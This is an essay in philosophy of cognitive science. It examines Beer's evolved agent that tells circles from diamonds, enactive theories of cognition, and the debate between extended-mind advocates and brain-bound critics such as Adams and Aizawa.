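Beer tested when the agent decides by swapping a circle for a diamond, or the reverse, at different points as the object fell. If the agent still behaved as if the original object were there, it had already decided by the time of the swap.

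The agent's commitment came and went as the object fell, rather than appearing at one moment and lasting. With a circle, the agent was uncommitted while it first centred the object and largely committed during the first sweep. During later sweeps it was uncommitted again, except each time it changed direction, and it finally settled at about the last change of direction, 38 time units into the fall. The pattern was less clear with diamonds. The agent was fairly committed from about 27 time units but wavered somewhat after that. Beer concludes that it makes little sense to say the agent made a decision and then acted on it. He compares this with work by Townsend and Busemeyer, though his agent has nothing corresponding to the threshold in their decision field theory.

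The philosopher Andy Clark gives one reason to be careful with this result. In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, a commentary on Beer's study, he points out that the test treats a decision as an irreversible commitment. People often decide something firmly and then change their minds, sometimes without learning anything new, and we don't usually conclude that the earlier decision wasn't real. Beer's test measures when a late change in the object can still affect the outcome, but for a creature that can reconsider, this would not tell us when it had decided.

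The other reason is that Fitzpatrick ran the same test and got a different answer. His agent responded to a swap if it came early and ignored it if it came late, with a single sensitive period in between. He also suddenly perturbed the state of each interneuron at various times. Perturbing three of the five never changed the outcome. Perturbing either of the other two reversed the agent's response, but only during roughly the same period, between 50 and 100 steps into a run of about 300. This agent's "decision" therefore happens at a fairly definite time. Its eye covered twice the angle of Beer's, which may help explain the difference, but the network layout and the task were the same. The repeated making and unmaking of a decision looks specific to Beer's agent and may not be general among agents that solve this problem.

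### The whole system at once

Beer then set out to explain all this behaviour at three levels, beginning with the complete system of sixteen equations. Since the object is always falling, y never stops decreasing, so the system as a whole has no resting states or cycles. The agent's behaviour is therefore entirely transient, and the attractors that help explain a single neuron don't help here.

Nobody can picture a path through sixteen dimensions, so Beer chose three variables that show the structure clearly: the height of the object (from the environment), its horizontal position relative to the agent (from the body), and the output of interneuron 9 (from the brain). In this plot, the 24 trials form two bundles of paths, one for objects that start on the left and one for objects that start on the right. The bundles wind around each other as the agent sweeps back and forth.

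For circles, the bundles cross three times, and where they would cross a fourth time they instead run together along the centreline, which produces a catch. As α increases and the object gets wider, the whole pattern shifts to earlier in the fall and the bundles begin to miss each other at this point, until by α = 0.5 they no longer run together at all. At about α = 0.8 the pattern has shifted so far that they run together at the third crossing, which produces the odd peak in catching near α = 0.85.

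If that is right, there should be more peaks. Objects wider than the diamond should make the bundles meet at the second crossing, and still wider ones at the first. Beer tried diamonds up to 100 units wide. The agent avoided most of them up to a width of about 47.7, caught more of them from there to about 54.5, avoided them again, and from about 59 upwards caught them more and more often. The agent's behaviour with ordinary circles and diamonds would not have led anyone to look for these peaks, so predicting them successfully is evidence that the winding bundles are more than a way to draw the data. But Beer says that the analysis at this level is mainly descriptive. It shows how the paths are arranged but not what makes them wind or unwind.

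### Freezing the object

Beer separated the agent from its environment by supposing that an object was fixed at one point in the agent's field of view. The sensory inputs are then constant, and the network on its own has attractors, which are always resting states. Beer could therefore calculate, for every position of the object, the speed and direction of movement that the network would eventually settle on. The result is a map of the field of view with three main kinds of region. In *centring* regions the agent moves to bring the object to the middle, in *avoidance* regions it moves away, and in *still* regions it stops. In some places the network has more than one attractor, so its response depends on the state it was already in.

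The agent's motion never quite matches the map, because the object moves and the attractor changes before the network can settle. This lag, which Beer calls "neuronal inertia", explains the scanning. When the object is to one side, the agent moves to centre it but overshoots because its neurons take time to respond. The object is then on the other side, and the same thing happens in reverse. The lag is essential to how the agent works, because performance dropped sharply when Beer removed it by making the interneurons respond faster.

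A circle's path swings across the middle until it enters a still region at a moment when the agent has too little inertia to carry it out. The path stays there, and the agent catches the circle. For a diamond, the avoidance regions on either side of the middle are much larger and reach higher up. They push the path outwards after the first sweep, so it never gets trapped.

The regions differ because of simple geometry. Their boundaries lie where a ray starts or stops touching the object. The upper still region begins where the middle five rays all hit the object. The outermost of those five is 10° from the vertical, so for a centred diamond of width w this happens at a height of

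$$y = \frac{w}{2\tan 10^\circ} \approx 2.8\,w$$

That is about 120 for the normal diamond and about 85 for one as narrow as the circle. In the normal catch, the fourth crossing of the centreline comes about 13.6 units below this point. Beer asked how wide an object would have to be for each of the earlier crossings to come 13.6 units below it, and the three answers agreed fairly well with the widths at which the three extra peaks begin. He could now say roughly where the extra peaks would be and why, whereas at the first level he could say only that there would be some.

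The map also explains the agent's mistakes. The agent misses circles when its sweeps get out of step with the regions, so a path that should have been trapped passes through an avoidance region first. Its commitment wavers for a similar reason, because swapping the object replaces one map with another, and the outcome depends on the agent's position and neural state at that moment. Because the outer edges of both maps are avoidance regions, the agent should move away from any object that starts far enough to one side, whatever its shape, and Beer confirmed that it does.

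Perhaps the most telling comparison is among four trials in which the object passes through the upper still region: a circle that the agent catches, a circle that it wrongly avoids, a diamond that it avoids and a diamond that it wrongly catches. In all four, the network is moving toward nearly the same attractor, where the agent stops moving. Whether the network gets there depends on its state when the object enters the region and on how long the object stays there. The correctly avoided diamond passes through so quickly that the network barely starts to respond. The map alone, without the lag, would predict the same outcome in all four trials.

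### Inside the network

The map still takes the network as given. At the last level Beer asked which neurons and connections produce it.

One interneuron, number 10, is rarely active. When Beer removed it, success with diamonds fell only from 99.38 to 99.18 per cent, but success with circles fell from 95.08 to 88.77 per cent, because the neuron has a small but important effect at one moment. The other four work as two mirror-image pairs. Interneurons 8 and 12 respond mainly to objects on their own side, and 9 and 11 mainly to objects on the opposite side. Each of them excites one motor neuron and inhibits the other, which drives the agent away from the interneuron's side. When the middle five rays or all seven touch an object, the inhibition from the sensory neurons outweighs the excitation, and all four fall silent. Nothing then makes the activity of the two motor neurons differ, so the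 agent stops, which produces the still region.

Adding up the effects of the four interneurons reproduces the map for circles quite closely, but the catch depends on timing. When a circle starts on the agent's right, interneuron 9 is active on each sweep from left to right and drives the movement. On the final sweep, interneuron 12 becomes active earlier than before. It strongly inhibits interneuron 9 and drives the motor neurons the opposite way, so the sweep ends early and the circle stays in the still region.

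Beer tested this by cutting the connection from interneuron 12 to interneuron 9 just as the circle entered the still region. Interneuron 9 then stayed active for about as long as on the earlier sweeps, and the agent overshot and avoided the circle much as it avoids a diamond, only one sweep later. Beer could not have worked out which connection to cut from the winding bundles or the map, and nobody could learn from the wiring diagram alone that an object 50 units wide will sometimes get caught.

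### Where the discrimination happens

Beer concludes that the difference between circles and diamonds emerges over time as a particular kind of network, in a particular body, interacts with an object falling at a particular speed, and that the network alone does not make the distinction. When the object is held still, the agent gives a stock response that depends on the height at which it is held, and at a height of 50 that response is wrong. He found no neuron or group of neurons that served as a circle detector, a corner detector or a record of the object's width, though whether this means that the agent has no representations is disputed. He also thinks the result should change how we think about perception. In his view, a sensory input perturbs a system that is already active, rather than putting the agent into a state that corresponds to the stimulus, and the effect depends on what the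 system was doing.

This is a very clear case for the explanatory claim. The width at which the agent switches from catching to avoiding depends on the angles between its rays, the speed of the fall and the lag of its neurons, so it could not be worked out from a complete description of the network alone.

The constitution claim is harder to derive from the experiment. Evolution changed only the 47 numbers in the network. A hopeless agent from the first generation had the same body and met the same objects, so the difference between the best agent and the worst lies entirely inside the "head". A defender of the brain-bound view can say that the agent needs a falling object to discriminate just as a fielder needs a ball to catch. Beer would reply that the algorithm selected for the final distance between agent and object, which is a property of the whole system. Both statements are true, and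 the experiment doesn't settle which view is right. Beer also grants that to explain the behaviour, rather than describe it, he had to separate the system into agent and environment and see how each affected the other.

Clark admired the analysis but worried about what it leaves out. A child playing the same game on a screen will sometimes judge the object correctly and know at once that her move is wrong, yet be unable to stop herself. Beer's agent has no such gap between judgement and action. A single small network produces all of its behaviour, and we can tell how it classified an object only from its movements. Clark suspects that treating neurons, body and object on equal terms, as the three-variable plot does, works well only because the agent is so simple. In a creature that can know it is making a mistake, some of the factors that affect action do so by affecting what the creature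 thinks, and he doubts that we can understand it without distinguishing those factors from the others. He allows that they need not all be in the brain, since people also think with their fingers or with pen and paper.

The objection is fair when applied to extrapolating from the agent to people. It applies less clearly to the 2003 study, which claims only that the agent does something minimally cognitive. Beer accepted a related complaint, that the object is always there to be sensed, so the task requires little that resembles thinking about absent things.

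### How much one agent can show

This agent sorts objects into categories, with a fairly sharp boundary, although no part of it detects the categories. One such example is enough to refute the claim that categorical behaviour must come from internal category detectors, but it is no evidence that humans or other animals work this way.

Beer acknowledges that many details of the result will depend on the researcher's choice of task, body and evolutionary algorithm. He had not established which of his findings would hold for other agents evolved on the same task, let alone on different tasks. He and his colleagues Hillel Chiel and John Gallagher had done this for simulated walking by comparing many successful walkers, but it remained to be done for discrimination.

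Every agent Fitzpatrick evolved also used width to tell circles from diamonds, but the mechanism differed from that of Beer's agent. In the agent he studied most closely, only two of the seven sensors mattered for the discrimination. As the agent moved under the object, a diamond was wide enough to touch the second of these sensors before it had left the first, while a circle left a gap. By artificially lengthening or shortening the gap, Fitzpatrick could make the agent do anything from full approach to full retreat. This method is tidier than the one Beer's agent uses and easier to describe in ordinary language. Fitzpatrick also cautioned that there may not be many general principles for this research to find, because adaptive behaviour is closely tied to particular bodies and environments. He thought the search worthwhile anyway, because invented creatures are much easier to experiment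 on. In his simulation he could show one sensor a circle while the other six got a diamond, which no biologist can do with an animal.

Other researchers adapted the task. In *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012), for example, agents with four sensors respond to falling blocks, and some controllers are built from logic-like gates instead of model neurons.

Beer's own group turned to tasks in which the agent has to act on something it can no longer sense. Gallagher and Beer gave an agent fifteen sensors and had it catch small squares, 10 units wide, that started up to 110 units to one side. All its sensors shut off permanently as soon as it began to move, so it had to observe the object first and then go to the right place without sensing it. Two of three evolutionary runs produced agents that did this reasonably well, with root-mean-square errors of about 15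 and 12 units on 2,000 random trials. The agent with the larger error had done better on the six positions used during evolution. It had apparently learned a handful of fixed destinations and could not go anywhere between them, while the other agent could go almost anywhere in its range.

These memory agents come closer than the circle catcher to what most people mean by cognition, since where they go depends on an object they are no longer in contact with. Gallagher and Beer did not work out how the agents do this. They asked whether some neuron or group of neurons represents the remembered position and, if none does, how else to explain an agent that stops in the right place without being able to see the object. In *May We Have Your Attention*, Beer and colleagues later studied agents that must attend to one falling object while keeping track of another, and found that they had to analyse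 the task itself before they could understand any agent that performed it.

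## The enactive view of cognition

Van Gelder said in 1998 that he was asking how cognitive agents work, not what makes something cognitive. Beer picked tasks that cognitive scientists would find interesting. Barandiaran and Moreno, in *On What Makes Certain Dynamical Systems Cognitive*, object that this leaves out half the problem. A bifurcation in a model of decision-making can also turn up in a model of a chemical reaction or an economy, so we can't tell from the mathematics which dynamical systems are cognitive. Computationalists say that cognitive systems are the ones that manipulate representations. Dynamicists who reject representations need a different answer, and Barandiaran and Moreno doubt that anyone can fully explain how cognitive agents work without saying what makes them cognitive.

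Enactive theorists hold that cognition is a living agent's regulation of its own interaction with its world, and that an interaction goes well or badly depending on whether it helps the agent stay alive. Van Gelder and Beer make no comparable claim about what cognition is for.

### What makes sugar good for a bacterium

A bacterium such as *Escherichia coli* swims in a fairly straight line for a second or so, tumbles, and sets off again in a random direction. It tumbles less often if the sugar concentration around it has been rising, so its runs up the gradient last longer than its runs down, and on average it drifts towards the sugar.

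*Enactivism*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the enactive view that sucrose is food chiefly because some organisms metabolize it, and not because of anything in its chemistry. Enactive theorists use the concept of autonomy to explain what about a bacterium makes sugar food for it. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012), in *The Enactive Approach*, define autonomy by two conditions, operational closure and precariousness.

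A biologist could interfere with the processes in and around a cell one at a time, drawing an arrow from A to B whenever stopping process A also stops process B. She draws no arrow if B merely changes. (Adjusting a thermostat changes a room's temperature, whereas unplugging the air conditioner stops temperature regulation.) A set of processes is *operationally closed* if each of them has an arrow coming in from another member of the set and an arrow going out to another member. In a cell, the membrane keeps the catalysts from drifting apart, which lets the metabolic reactions run, and the reactions make the materials that repair the membrane, so there are arrows in both directions.

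A closed network can still depend on things outside it. A plant depends on the sun, but the sun isn't part of the plant's network because it doesn't depend on the plant. The same is true of the bacterium and its sugar.

Closure alone is too weak a condition for autonomy. In a cellular automaton, a grid of squares that update according to the states of their neighbours, the squares can hold one another in equilibrium, but nobody would call the arrangement alive. Di Paolo and Thompson therefore add *precariousness*, the condition that each process in the network would run down without the network, even if it still had outside support. For example, a membrane falls apart without a metabolism to repair it. An autonomous system is thus always decaying, and it has to keep taking in matter and energy to delay its collapse.

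Self-production still isn't enough for cognition, because a self-producing network might simply persist while conditions suited it and die when they didn't. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, argued that it also needs *adaptivity*, the ability to register that conditions are getting better or worse and to act before they become fatal. (Humberto Maturana and Varela coined "autopoiesis", or self-production, for the way living things continually remake themselves.) When an autonomous system is adaptive, things in its surroundings are good or bad for it, and it treats them accordingly. This is *sense-making*, as when the bacterium swims towards the sugar.

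Di Paolo and Thompson then move from life to cognition, saying that a system is cognitive when its behaviour follows "the norm of the system's own continued existence and flourishing". They accept that people solve abstract problems, but regard this as a narrow kind of cognition that presupposes the broader kind. Mog Stapleton, who has written with Thompson, makes explicit that the view doesn't require the bacterium to have feelings about sugar. Critics suspect that "sense-making" is only a new name for self-regulating behaviour.

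Watt's governor keeps an engine near a set speed. That speed matters to the mill owner, but it makes no difference to whether the governor goes on existing. Likewise, when a diamond lands on Beer's agent, the agent's score in the evolutionary algorithm drops, but nothing happens to the agent itself. So neither is cognitive on the enactive definition, however well it performs.

One could object that natural selection also shaped the bacterium's ancestors, so its goals come from outside too. Barandiaran and Moreno answer that selection explains how the bacterium came to be as it is, but doesn't give it a purpose now. Selecting cars for their colour, for example, wouldn't give any car the purpose of pleasing us. Sugar is good for the bacterium because the processes that make up the bacterium would stop without it.

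If that is right, we might expect a bacterium's swimming to depend on the state of its metabolism. Biologists long assumed that it didn't. Di Paolo and Thompson cite a 2001 article by Gladys Alexandre and Igor Zhulin that describes several exceptions. Some species ignore chemicals they can't metabolise, even when those chemicals excite their sensors just as a nutrient does. Blocking the metabolism of one attractant stops bacteria from swimming towards it but not towards others, and supplying a different usable nutrient can stop them from swimming towards any attractant. Matthew Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo reproduced these effects in a 2010 simulation in which a self-sustaining cycle of reactions modulates the swimming.

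However, Julius Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals it can hardly use. In such cases the behaviour helps the bacterium survive because of its evolutionary history, not because the cell detects how the chemical affects it. That is awkward for a theory that derives norms from the organism's present organisation.

### The body as part of cognition

The enactive definition leads quickly to the constitution claim. If cognition is sense-making, and sense-making is something a self-maintaining body does, then the body is part of cognition and not just a cause acting on it. Di Paolo and Thompson draw this conclusion. The argument is valid, so a defender of the brain-bound view has to deny that cognition is sense-making, and can do so by reserving "cognition" for things like remembering and reasoning. It doesn't help much to reply that reasoning presupposes sense-making,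 because reasoning also presupposes breathing, and that doesn't make breathing part of cognition.

The definition does better on a problem that van Gelder left open when he allowed that theorists partly choose where to draw a system's boundary. For Di Paolo and Thompson, the biologist chooses which processes to look at, but whether those processes form a closed network is a fact about the processes themselves. The boundary need not be the skin. Some insects and spiders breathe underwater from air bubbles trapped in their hairs, and oxygen flows in from the water as they use it up. Di Paolo and others count the bubble as part of the animal's self-sustaining network. But by the same test, the sugar is not part of the bacterium's network. So the argument from autonomy makes a much stronger case that the body is part of cognition than that the surrounding world is.

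### A definition that leaves the bacterium out

Barandiaran and Moreno accept most of this as an account of life and agency, but think cognition needs more. They point out that cognitive failure is something like coma, madness or incoherent behaviour, rather than death or illness.

Barandiaran and Moreno give the example of a dog called Coggy, who normally greets his owner Phil and one day barks at him because he smells different. Barking does nothing for Coggy's metabolism, and it doesn't look like an evolutionary adaptation or a learned response. They suggest that Coggy's habitual way of identifying Phil has broken down, and that he is reacting to a threat to the coherence of his experience.

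They explain this through the nervous system. Metabolism builds and feeds the neurons but does not determine most of what they do. To predict what a neuron will do next, you would look at other neurons and at what the animal is sensing and doing, rather than at organs such as the kidneys. Patterns of activity, which they call dynamic structures, form within this partly independent domain, and each sustains some way of interacting with the world. A structure lasts only while the interaction goes roughly as expected. The structures also come to depend on one another, so when one fails the disturbance can spread. Together they form a web that maintains itself through behaviour, much as a cell maintains itself through chemistry.

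On their definition, a system has minimally cognitive organisation when it adaptively preserves such a web through continuous interaction with its body and its environment. Emotion plays a part in this. The parts of the nervous system that regulate the internal organs first stabilise whichever structures are good for the body, and later, they suggest, help to keep the web itself coherent. The web need not consist of neurons, but it must be a partly independent domain of this kind inside a living body. A bacterium is an agent with a meaningful environment, but it isn't cognitive because it has no such web.

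Barandiaran and Moreno admire Beer's method but object to its focus on behaviour. Someone could use it to evolve a robot that reacts differently when a familiar object has the wrong smell. The robot would behave as Coggy does but have no web of habits to protect. They recommend modelling the organisation directly, for instance by rewarding simulated agents for stabilising an internal variable that only interaction can maintain. The proposal seems reasonable, but their definition is a conjecture about brains, and they acknowledge that nobody had studied the global dynamics of a brain at the scale needed to test it.

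### Perceiving as know-how

The theorists discussed so far belong to a strand that many call autopoietic enactivism, although Barandiaran prefers "autonomist" because the theory has moved well beyond autopoiesis. A second strand, sensorimotor enactivism, starts from perception. When you look at a tomato, only the facing side affects your eyes, yet you see a whole, solid tomato. In *The enactive approach*, the philosopher Alva Noë (2021) attributes this to practical knowledge. You know, without having to put it into words, how what you see would change if you moved, so the far side is present to you as something accessible. Noë and the psychologist Kevin O'Regan call such regular links between movement and sensation *sensorimotor contingencies*.

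Noë objects to the brain-bound view because he thinks perceiving is an achievement of the whole animal. He argues that pictures or sentences in the head can't explain how the world shows up for someone, because they are themselves devices for making things show up. He thinks a theory that begins with the brain alone will never account for the person. He says the same of theories that begin with interactions among brain, body and environment, so his objection also applies to van Gelder and Beer.

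But a brain-bound theorist can accept the tomato example and say that the practical knowledge is stored in the brain. To rule this out, Noë needs his further claim that this knowledge is a skill of the animal and can't be reduced to a state of one of its organs.

### Minds without content

The philosopher Daniel Hutto introduced the third strand, radical enactivism, in 2005 and developed it with Erik Myin in their 2013 book *Radicalizing Enactivism*. They think Noë's talk of knowledge concedes too much. They also reject the idea that simple organisms create and consume meanings. They want to explain basic minds without attributing *content* to them, where content is something that can be true or false, accurate or inaccurate.

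Hutto and Myin's main argument is what they call the hard problem of content. The number of rings in a tree trunk varies with the tree's age, but the rings aren't a claim about its age and can't be false. Similarly, activity in a bacterium's receptors varies with the sugar outside. Someone trying to explain content by natural facts can either rely on this kind of correlation, which isn't content, or assume a richer kind of information and then have to explain where it came from. Hutto and Myin doubt that anyone has explained this, though the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several philosophers who think the problem can be solved or avoided. Hutto and Myin conclude that content comes only with language and other shared practices.

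On this view, the bacterium's swimming is directed at sugar because such responses were useful in the past, but it does not represent sugar. If a chemist lures the bacterium with a useless substitute, it wastes effort but has not got anything wrong. Hutto and Myin argue that basic cognition was never confined to the brain, because it consists of patterns of interaction between organisms and their environments.

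Noë replies that they have kept a brain-bound assumption. They argue that an animal can perceive and track things without internal structures that stand for those things, and infer that its experience has no content. This follows only if whatever an experience presents must be represented inside the head. He has a point about that inference, but it doesn't answer the argument from tree rings, which applies wherever content is supposed to be located. He responds to that argument by proposing that we drop the notion of content altogether when explaining how the world shows up for animals.

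### Four kinds of sensorimotor regularity

Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran (2013), in *A Dynamical Systems Account of Sensorimotor Contingencies*, brought Beer's method to bear on Noë's strand. They thought that "sensorimotor contingency" covered several different things, and separated four of them. Take someone judging how soft a sponge is by squeezing it between finger and thumb:

- The *sensorimotor environment* is how sensation would change with any movement at all, whatever the person actually does. Closing the fingers raises the pressure on the skin, for example.
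- The *sensorimotor habitat* is the set of paths that this person really takes through those possibilities, given how she responds to what she feels. Perhaps she squeezes until the sponge resists by a certain amount, lets go, and squeezes again.
- A *sensorimotor coordination* is a reliable pattern within the habitat that helps with a task. If she always stops at the same resistance, the distance her fingers have travelled tells her how soft the sponge is.
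- A *sensorimotor strategy* is an organisation of such patterns that she uses because it is better by some standard. A worker who sorts thousands of sponges a day will care about speed.

Most published examples were of the sensorimotor environment, in which the theorist can vary movement freely. They don't explain why people squeeze sponges and stroke tables rather than the reverse.

To see how the kinds fit together, Buhrmann and colleagues evolved an agent that moves left and right along a line whose ends join to form a circle. It meets bell-shaped hills and has to approach the tops of narrow ones and leave wide ones. Its one sensor measures the distance to whatever is directly in front of it, much as a blind person might explore a shape with a cane. One neuron receives the rate of change of this signal, feeds back on itself, and drives a second neuron that sets the agent's velocity.

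If a hill has height h and width w, and the agent is at distance p from its centre moving at velocity v, the input is

$$v\,\frac{d}{dp}\left(h\,e^{-p^2/2w^2}\right) = -\,\frac{v\,h\,p}{w^2}\,e^{-p^2/2w^2}$$

This formula describes the sensorimotor environment. The input is strongest at p = ±w, where its size is about 0.61vh/w, so doubling the width halves this maximum. A tall wide hill can give the same reading as a low narrow one, so a single reading can't show which kind of hill it is. The formula also gives the same value if p and v both change sign. Buhrmann and colleagues correctly predicted from this symmetry that an agent with its motor reversed would still tell the hills apart but would scan the opposite side of the peak.

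The formula can't explain how the agent tells narrow hills from wide ones, because it leaves out the network. With the input held constant, the network always settles on one of two velocities, or attractors, about 0.6 in one direction and 0.2 in the other. For some inputs it can settle on either. Neither velocity is zero, so the agent can stay near a peak only by going back and forth. It approaches both kinds of hill in the same way. On a narrow hill it passes far enough through the region of one attractor to come out the other side, then alternates between the two attractors while edging towards the top. On a wide hill it doesn't get as far through, so one attractor captures it and it leaves the hill.

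During the alternation, the network's state is always moving toward an attractor that shifts before the state reaches it. The stable rhythm is a property of the agent and hill together, as it was of the model neuron and the lamp. This is good evidence for the explanatory claim in a system even simpler than Beer's. Buhrmann and colleagues also conclude that nothing in the network represents the regularities it exploits.

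We can learn little about sense-making from the model, however. It was too simple to illustrate the fourth kind of regularity, the strategy, which involves standards of better and worse. The evolutionary algorithm determines what counts as success for this agent, as it did for Beer's. Buhrmann and colleagues deliberately leave open where norms come from, and by their definitions a working guided missile also has sensorimotor coordinations.

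Norms are harder to build into a simulation. Di Paolo and Thompson hold that a simulation can approximate some aspects of autonomy but can't fully capture precariousness, because a decay term in an equation is one more rule that the computer reliably carries out. Beer has since taken up the concept himself, in *The theoretical foundations of enaction* (Beer and Di Paolo, 2023). The paper uses the glider, a pattern of five live squares in the cellular automaton Game of Life that keeps re-forming a little further along the grid. Beer and Di Paolo distinguish three kinds of precariousness, which they call systemic, processual and thermodynamic. The glider is a useful test because one wrong square can destroy it, although nothing in the grid ever wears out or runs short of fuel.

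## Whether the body and the world are parts of cognition or only affect it

Enactive theorists define cognition as something that living bodies do, which makes the body part of it. Anyone who rejects that definition needs another reason to count anything outside the brain as part of cognition, rather than only as a cause of what happens in the brain. Defenders of the brain-bound view don't think there is one, and their case doesn't depend on the skull being special.

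### Why coupling is not enough

*The bounds of cognition* (Adams and Aizawa, 2001) gives two examples of processes that depend on things outside the place where they happen. The first is a thermostat containing a strip made of two metals. As the room warms, one metal expands more than the other, so the strip bends and the heater switches off. The room then cools, the strip straightens and the heater comes back on. The strip and the room are coupled, but the metal expands only in the strip. The second example is the kidneys, which can filter blood only because the heart keeps pumping it to them. The filtering also depends on the valves and the width of the vessels, but it takes place only in the kidneys.

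So we can't infer that something is part of a process merely because it interacts with it. Adams and Aizawa later named this inference the "coupling-constitution fallacy", and they accuse van Gelder, Andy Clark and several others of it. Their paper *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* opens with a joke at Clark's expense, in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician.

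Adams and Aizawa don't claim that cognition must be in the brain. Some spiders inject their prey with enzymes and then suck out the partly digested food, so some of their digestion happens outside their bodies. Cognition could have turned out like that, but Adams and Aizawa think it has turned out more like muscle contraction, which doesn't extend beyond a person's hands when she cuts a branch with long-handled shears.

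Neurology provides the positive evidence that cognition takes place in the brain. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could still hold a conversation and remember his childhood, but he forgot new events within minutes. When the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield applied a weak current to the temporal lobes of awake patients, a few of them heard music or saw a scene that wasn't there. Lesions show that particular capacities depend on particular tissue. The stimulation results suggest the stronger claim that, in a living person, brain activity can be enough to produce an experience of something that isn't there. They provide much less evidence about activities such as catching, which require an object outside the body.

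### Content that nobody assigned

If coupling doesn't make a thing part of cognition, some other criterion is needed. Adams and Aizawa propose two necessary conditions but don't claim to have a complete theory.

The first is that cognition involves *underived content*, which is content that does not depend on people agreeing what something means. The numeral 7 has derived content, since it stands for seven because people agreed that it should. A thought that the cat is on the mat has underived content. People can decide that a yellow flag will mean surrender because they can point to the flag, but nobody can pick out a state of someone's brain and assign it a meaning.

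The second condition is that cognitive processes work in a particular way, which psychologists are still trying to discover. Producing the right behaviour is not enough. For example, a program that held a conversation by looking up each reply in a huge list would not be thinking.

When someone multiplies 347 by 957 on paper, the numerals have only derived content, and graphite rubbing off on paper is nothing like what neurons do. For both reasons, Adams and Aizawa think the writing is an aid to cognition and not a part of it. They think the same holds for every tool that people actually use.

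There is no agreed theory of underived content. Adams and Aizawa point to several candidates, such as Fred Dretske's proposal that a state means a property if its function in the system is to indicate that property, but these conflict with one another. Hutto and Myin would say that none of them works for basic minds. If they are right, either much of perception isn't cognitive or the first condition is wrong.

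### Dynamics inside the head

In *Dynamics and Cognition*, Shapiro (2013) argues that many dynamicists are wrong to believe that their approach commits them to placing cognition outside the head and explaining it without representations. He traces the error partly to redefining cognition as intelligent behaviour, which he considers unjustified, and partly to the idea that experiments can settle a conceptual question.

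Whether cognition extends beyond the network in Beer's agent depends on the definition of cognition. If cognition is behaviour such as catching a circle, it includes the agent's body and the circle, but this follows from the definition and not from Beer's simulation. If cognition is whatever inside the agent leads it to catch circles, the same sixteen equations describe a cognitive network interacting with its surroundings. Schöner's work, which locates cognitive dynamics inside the nervous system, shows that a dynamicist can accept the second definition.

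This is a fair criticism of van Gelder, who drew the boundary of the cognitive system widely and declined to say what makes a process cognitive. It is less effective against Di Paolo and Thompson, who also reject the standard definition but argue for a replacement. Shapiro would have to show that their argument fails. Both sides need more than tradition, since scientists can inherit a bad definition.

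### The falling block and the notebook

The best-known argument for cognition outside the head is meant to work without redefining cognition. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) starts with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape through 90 degrees in the imagination takes about a second. Turning it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, and players often do this to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the computer does. We would count the implant's work as part of her thinking. They conclude that we should count the computer's work too, because the only difference is where it happens. Their general principle is that if a process would count as cognitive in the head, it counts as cognitive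 outside it.

Clark and Chalmers apply their argument to memory. Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries, and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, just as Inga did before she remembered. Taking away the notebook would damage his abilities as a brain lesion would damage hers.

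Adams and Aizawa reply that the cases differ in ways that matter. The shapes on the screen are the blocks to be fitted together, not representations of them. Unlike Inga, Otto has to turn pages and read, and the words he reads have only derived content. Two processes can also match step for step and still be different, as melting and evaporation do.

Clark, in *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind*, answers that the pencil joke wrongly expects a part of a cognitive system to think by itself. A single neuron in the visual cortex doesn't think either, yet it belongs to a system that does. The appeal to coupling was meant to explain when an object becomes part of a cognitive system, and Clark requires that the object be reliably available, easy to consult and more or less automatically trusted. He accepts that a cognitive system may need some underived content, but sees no reason why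 every part should have it. Suppose that Martians could store exact images of pages they had seen and read those images later. We would surely count the images as part of a Martian's memory, although the writing in them gets its meaning from convention.

I think Clark is right about parts. The principle of equal treatment is weaker, because it depends on how finely we compare. If we compare how things work in detail, Otto's notebook is nothing like a hippocampus, but a Martian's memory may not be either. If we compare only what they contribute to behaviour, the notebook counts as part of cognition, and so perhaps does a phone that someone consults all day. Clark and Chalmers compare contributions to behaviour, while Adams and Aizawa compare the details, and both pairs need to give a reason for their choice.

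The two sides are closer than they seem. Clark says that he and Chalmers claimed only that minds would extend beyond the brain and body in fairly easily imagined circumstances, and left open how often they do. Adams and Aizawa agree that minds could extend this way.

### Two agents that hear each other

Otto's case is presented as a possible exception to the assumption that memory is normally in the head, but dynamicists don't usually accept that assumption. They reply that the coupling objection overlooks what happens when two systems interact densely in both directions. The philosopher Anthony Chemero has argued that a system and its surroundings then cannot be separated. He argues that inferring from coupling that the surroundings are part of the system is a fallacy only when the coupling is linear, which means roughly that effects are proportional to causes and simply add up.

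Froese, Gershenson and Rosenblueth (2013) built a simulation in *The Dynamically Extended Mind* to support this reply. They wanted a network with a property that is mathematically impossible for it in isolation, produced by influences that depend in turn on the network. Showing only that the surroundings change what the network does would not be enough, since any cause can do that.

The two agents are identical discs of radius 4 on an endless plane. Each has two motors and two sound sensors, and gives off a constant sound that it doesn't hear. The sound's loudness falls with the square of the distance, and the listener's own body muffles sound arriving from the far side, so the two sensors usually get different readings. The discs bounce off each other when they collide but can't feel the contact. An evolutionary algorithm rewarded agents for getting close to each other quickly and staying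 close over 300 units of time.

The networks belong to the same family as Beer's. Froese and colleagues started with agents that had three neurons, then twice removed a neuron and evolved the agents further. To their surprise, agents with a single neuron could still do the task. The agents spiral towards each other and then bump together repeatedly.

A single model neuron with a constant input can't oscillate. Its state is one number, and to oscillate, that number would have to rise and fall through the same values, but the equation allows only one direction of change at each value. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow, and the system never settles or exactly repeats itself. A smooth system needs at least three variables to be chaotic, because with only two, paths can't cross, and this rules out chaos for any path that stays within bounds.

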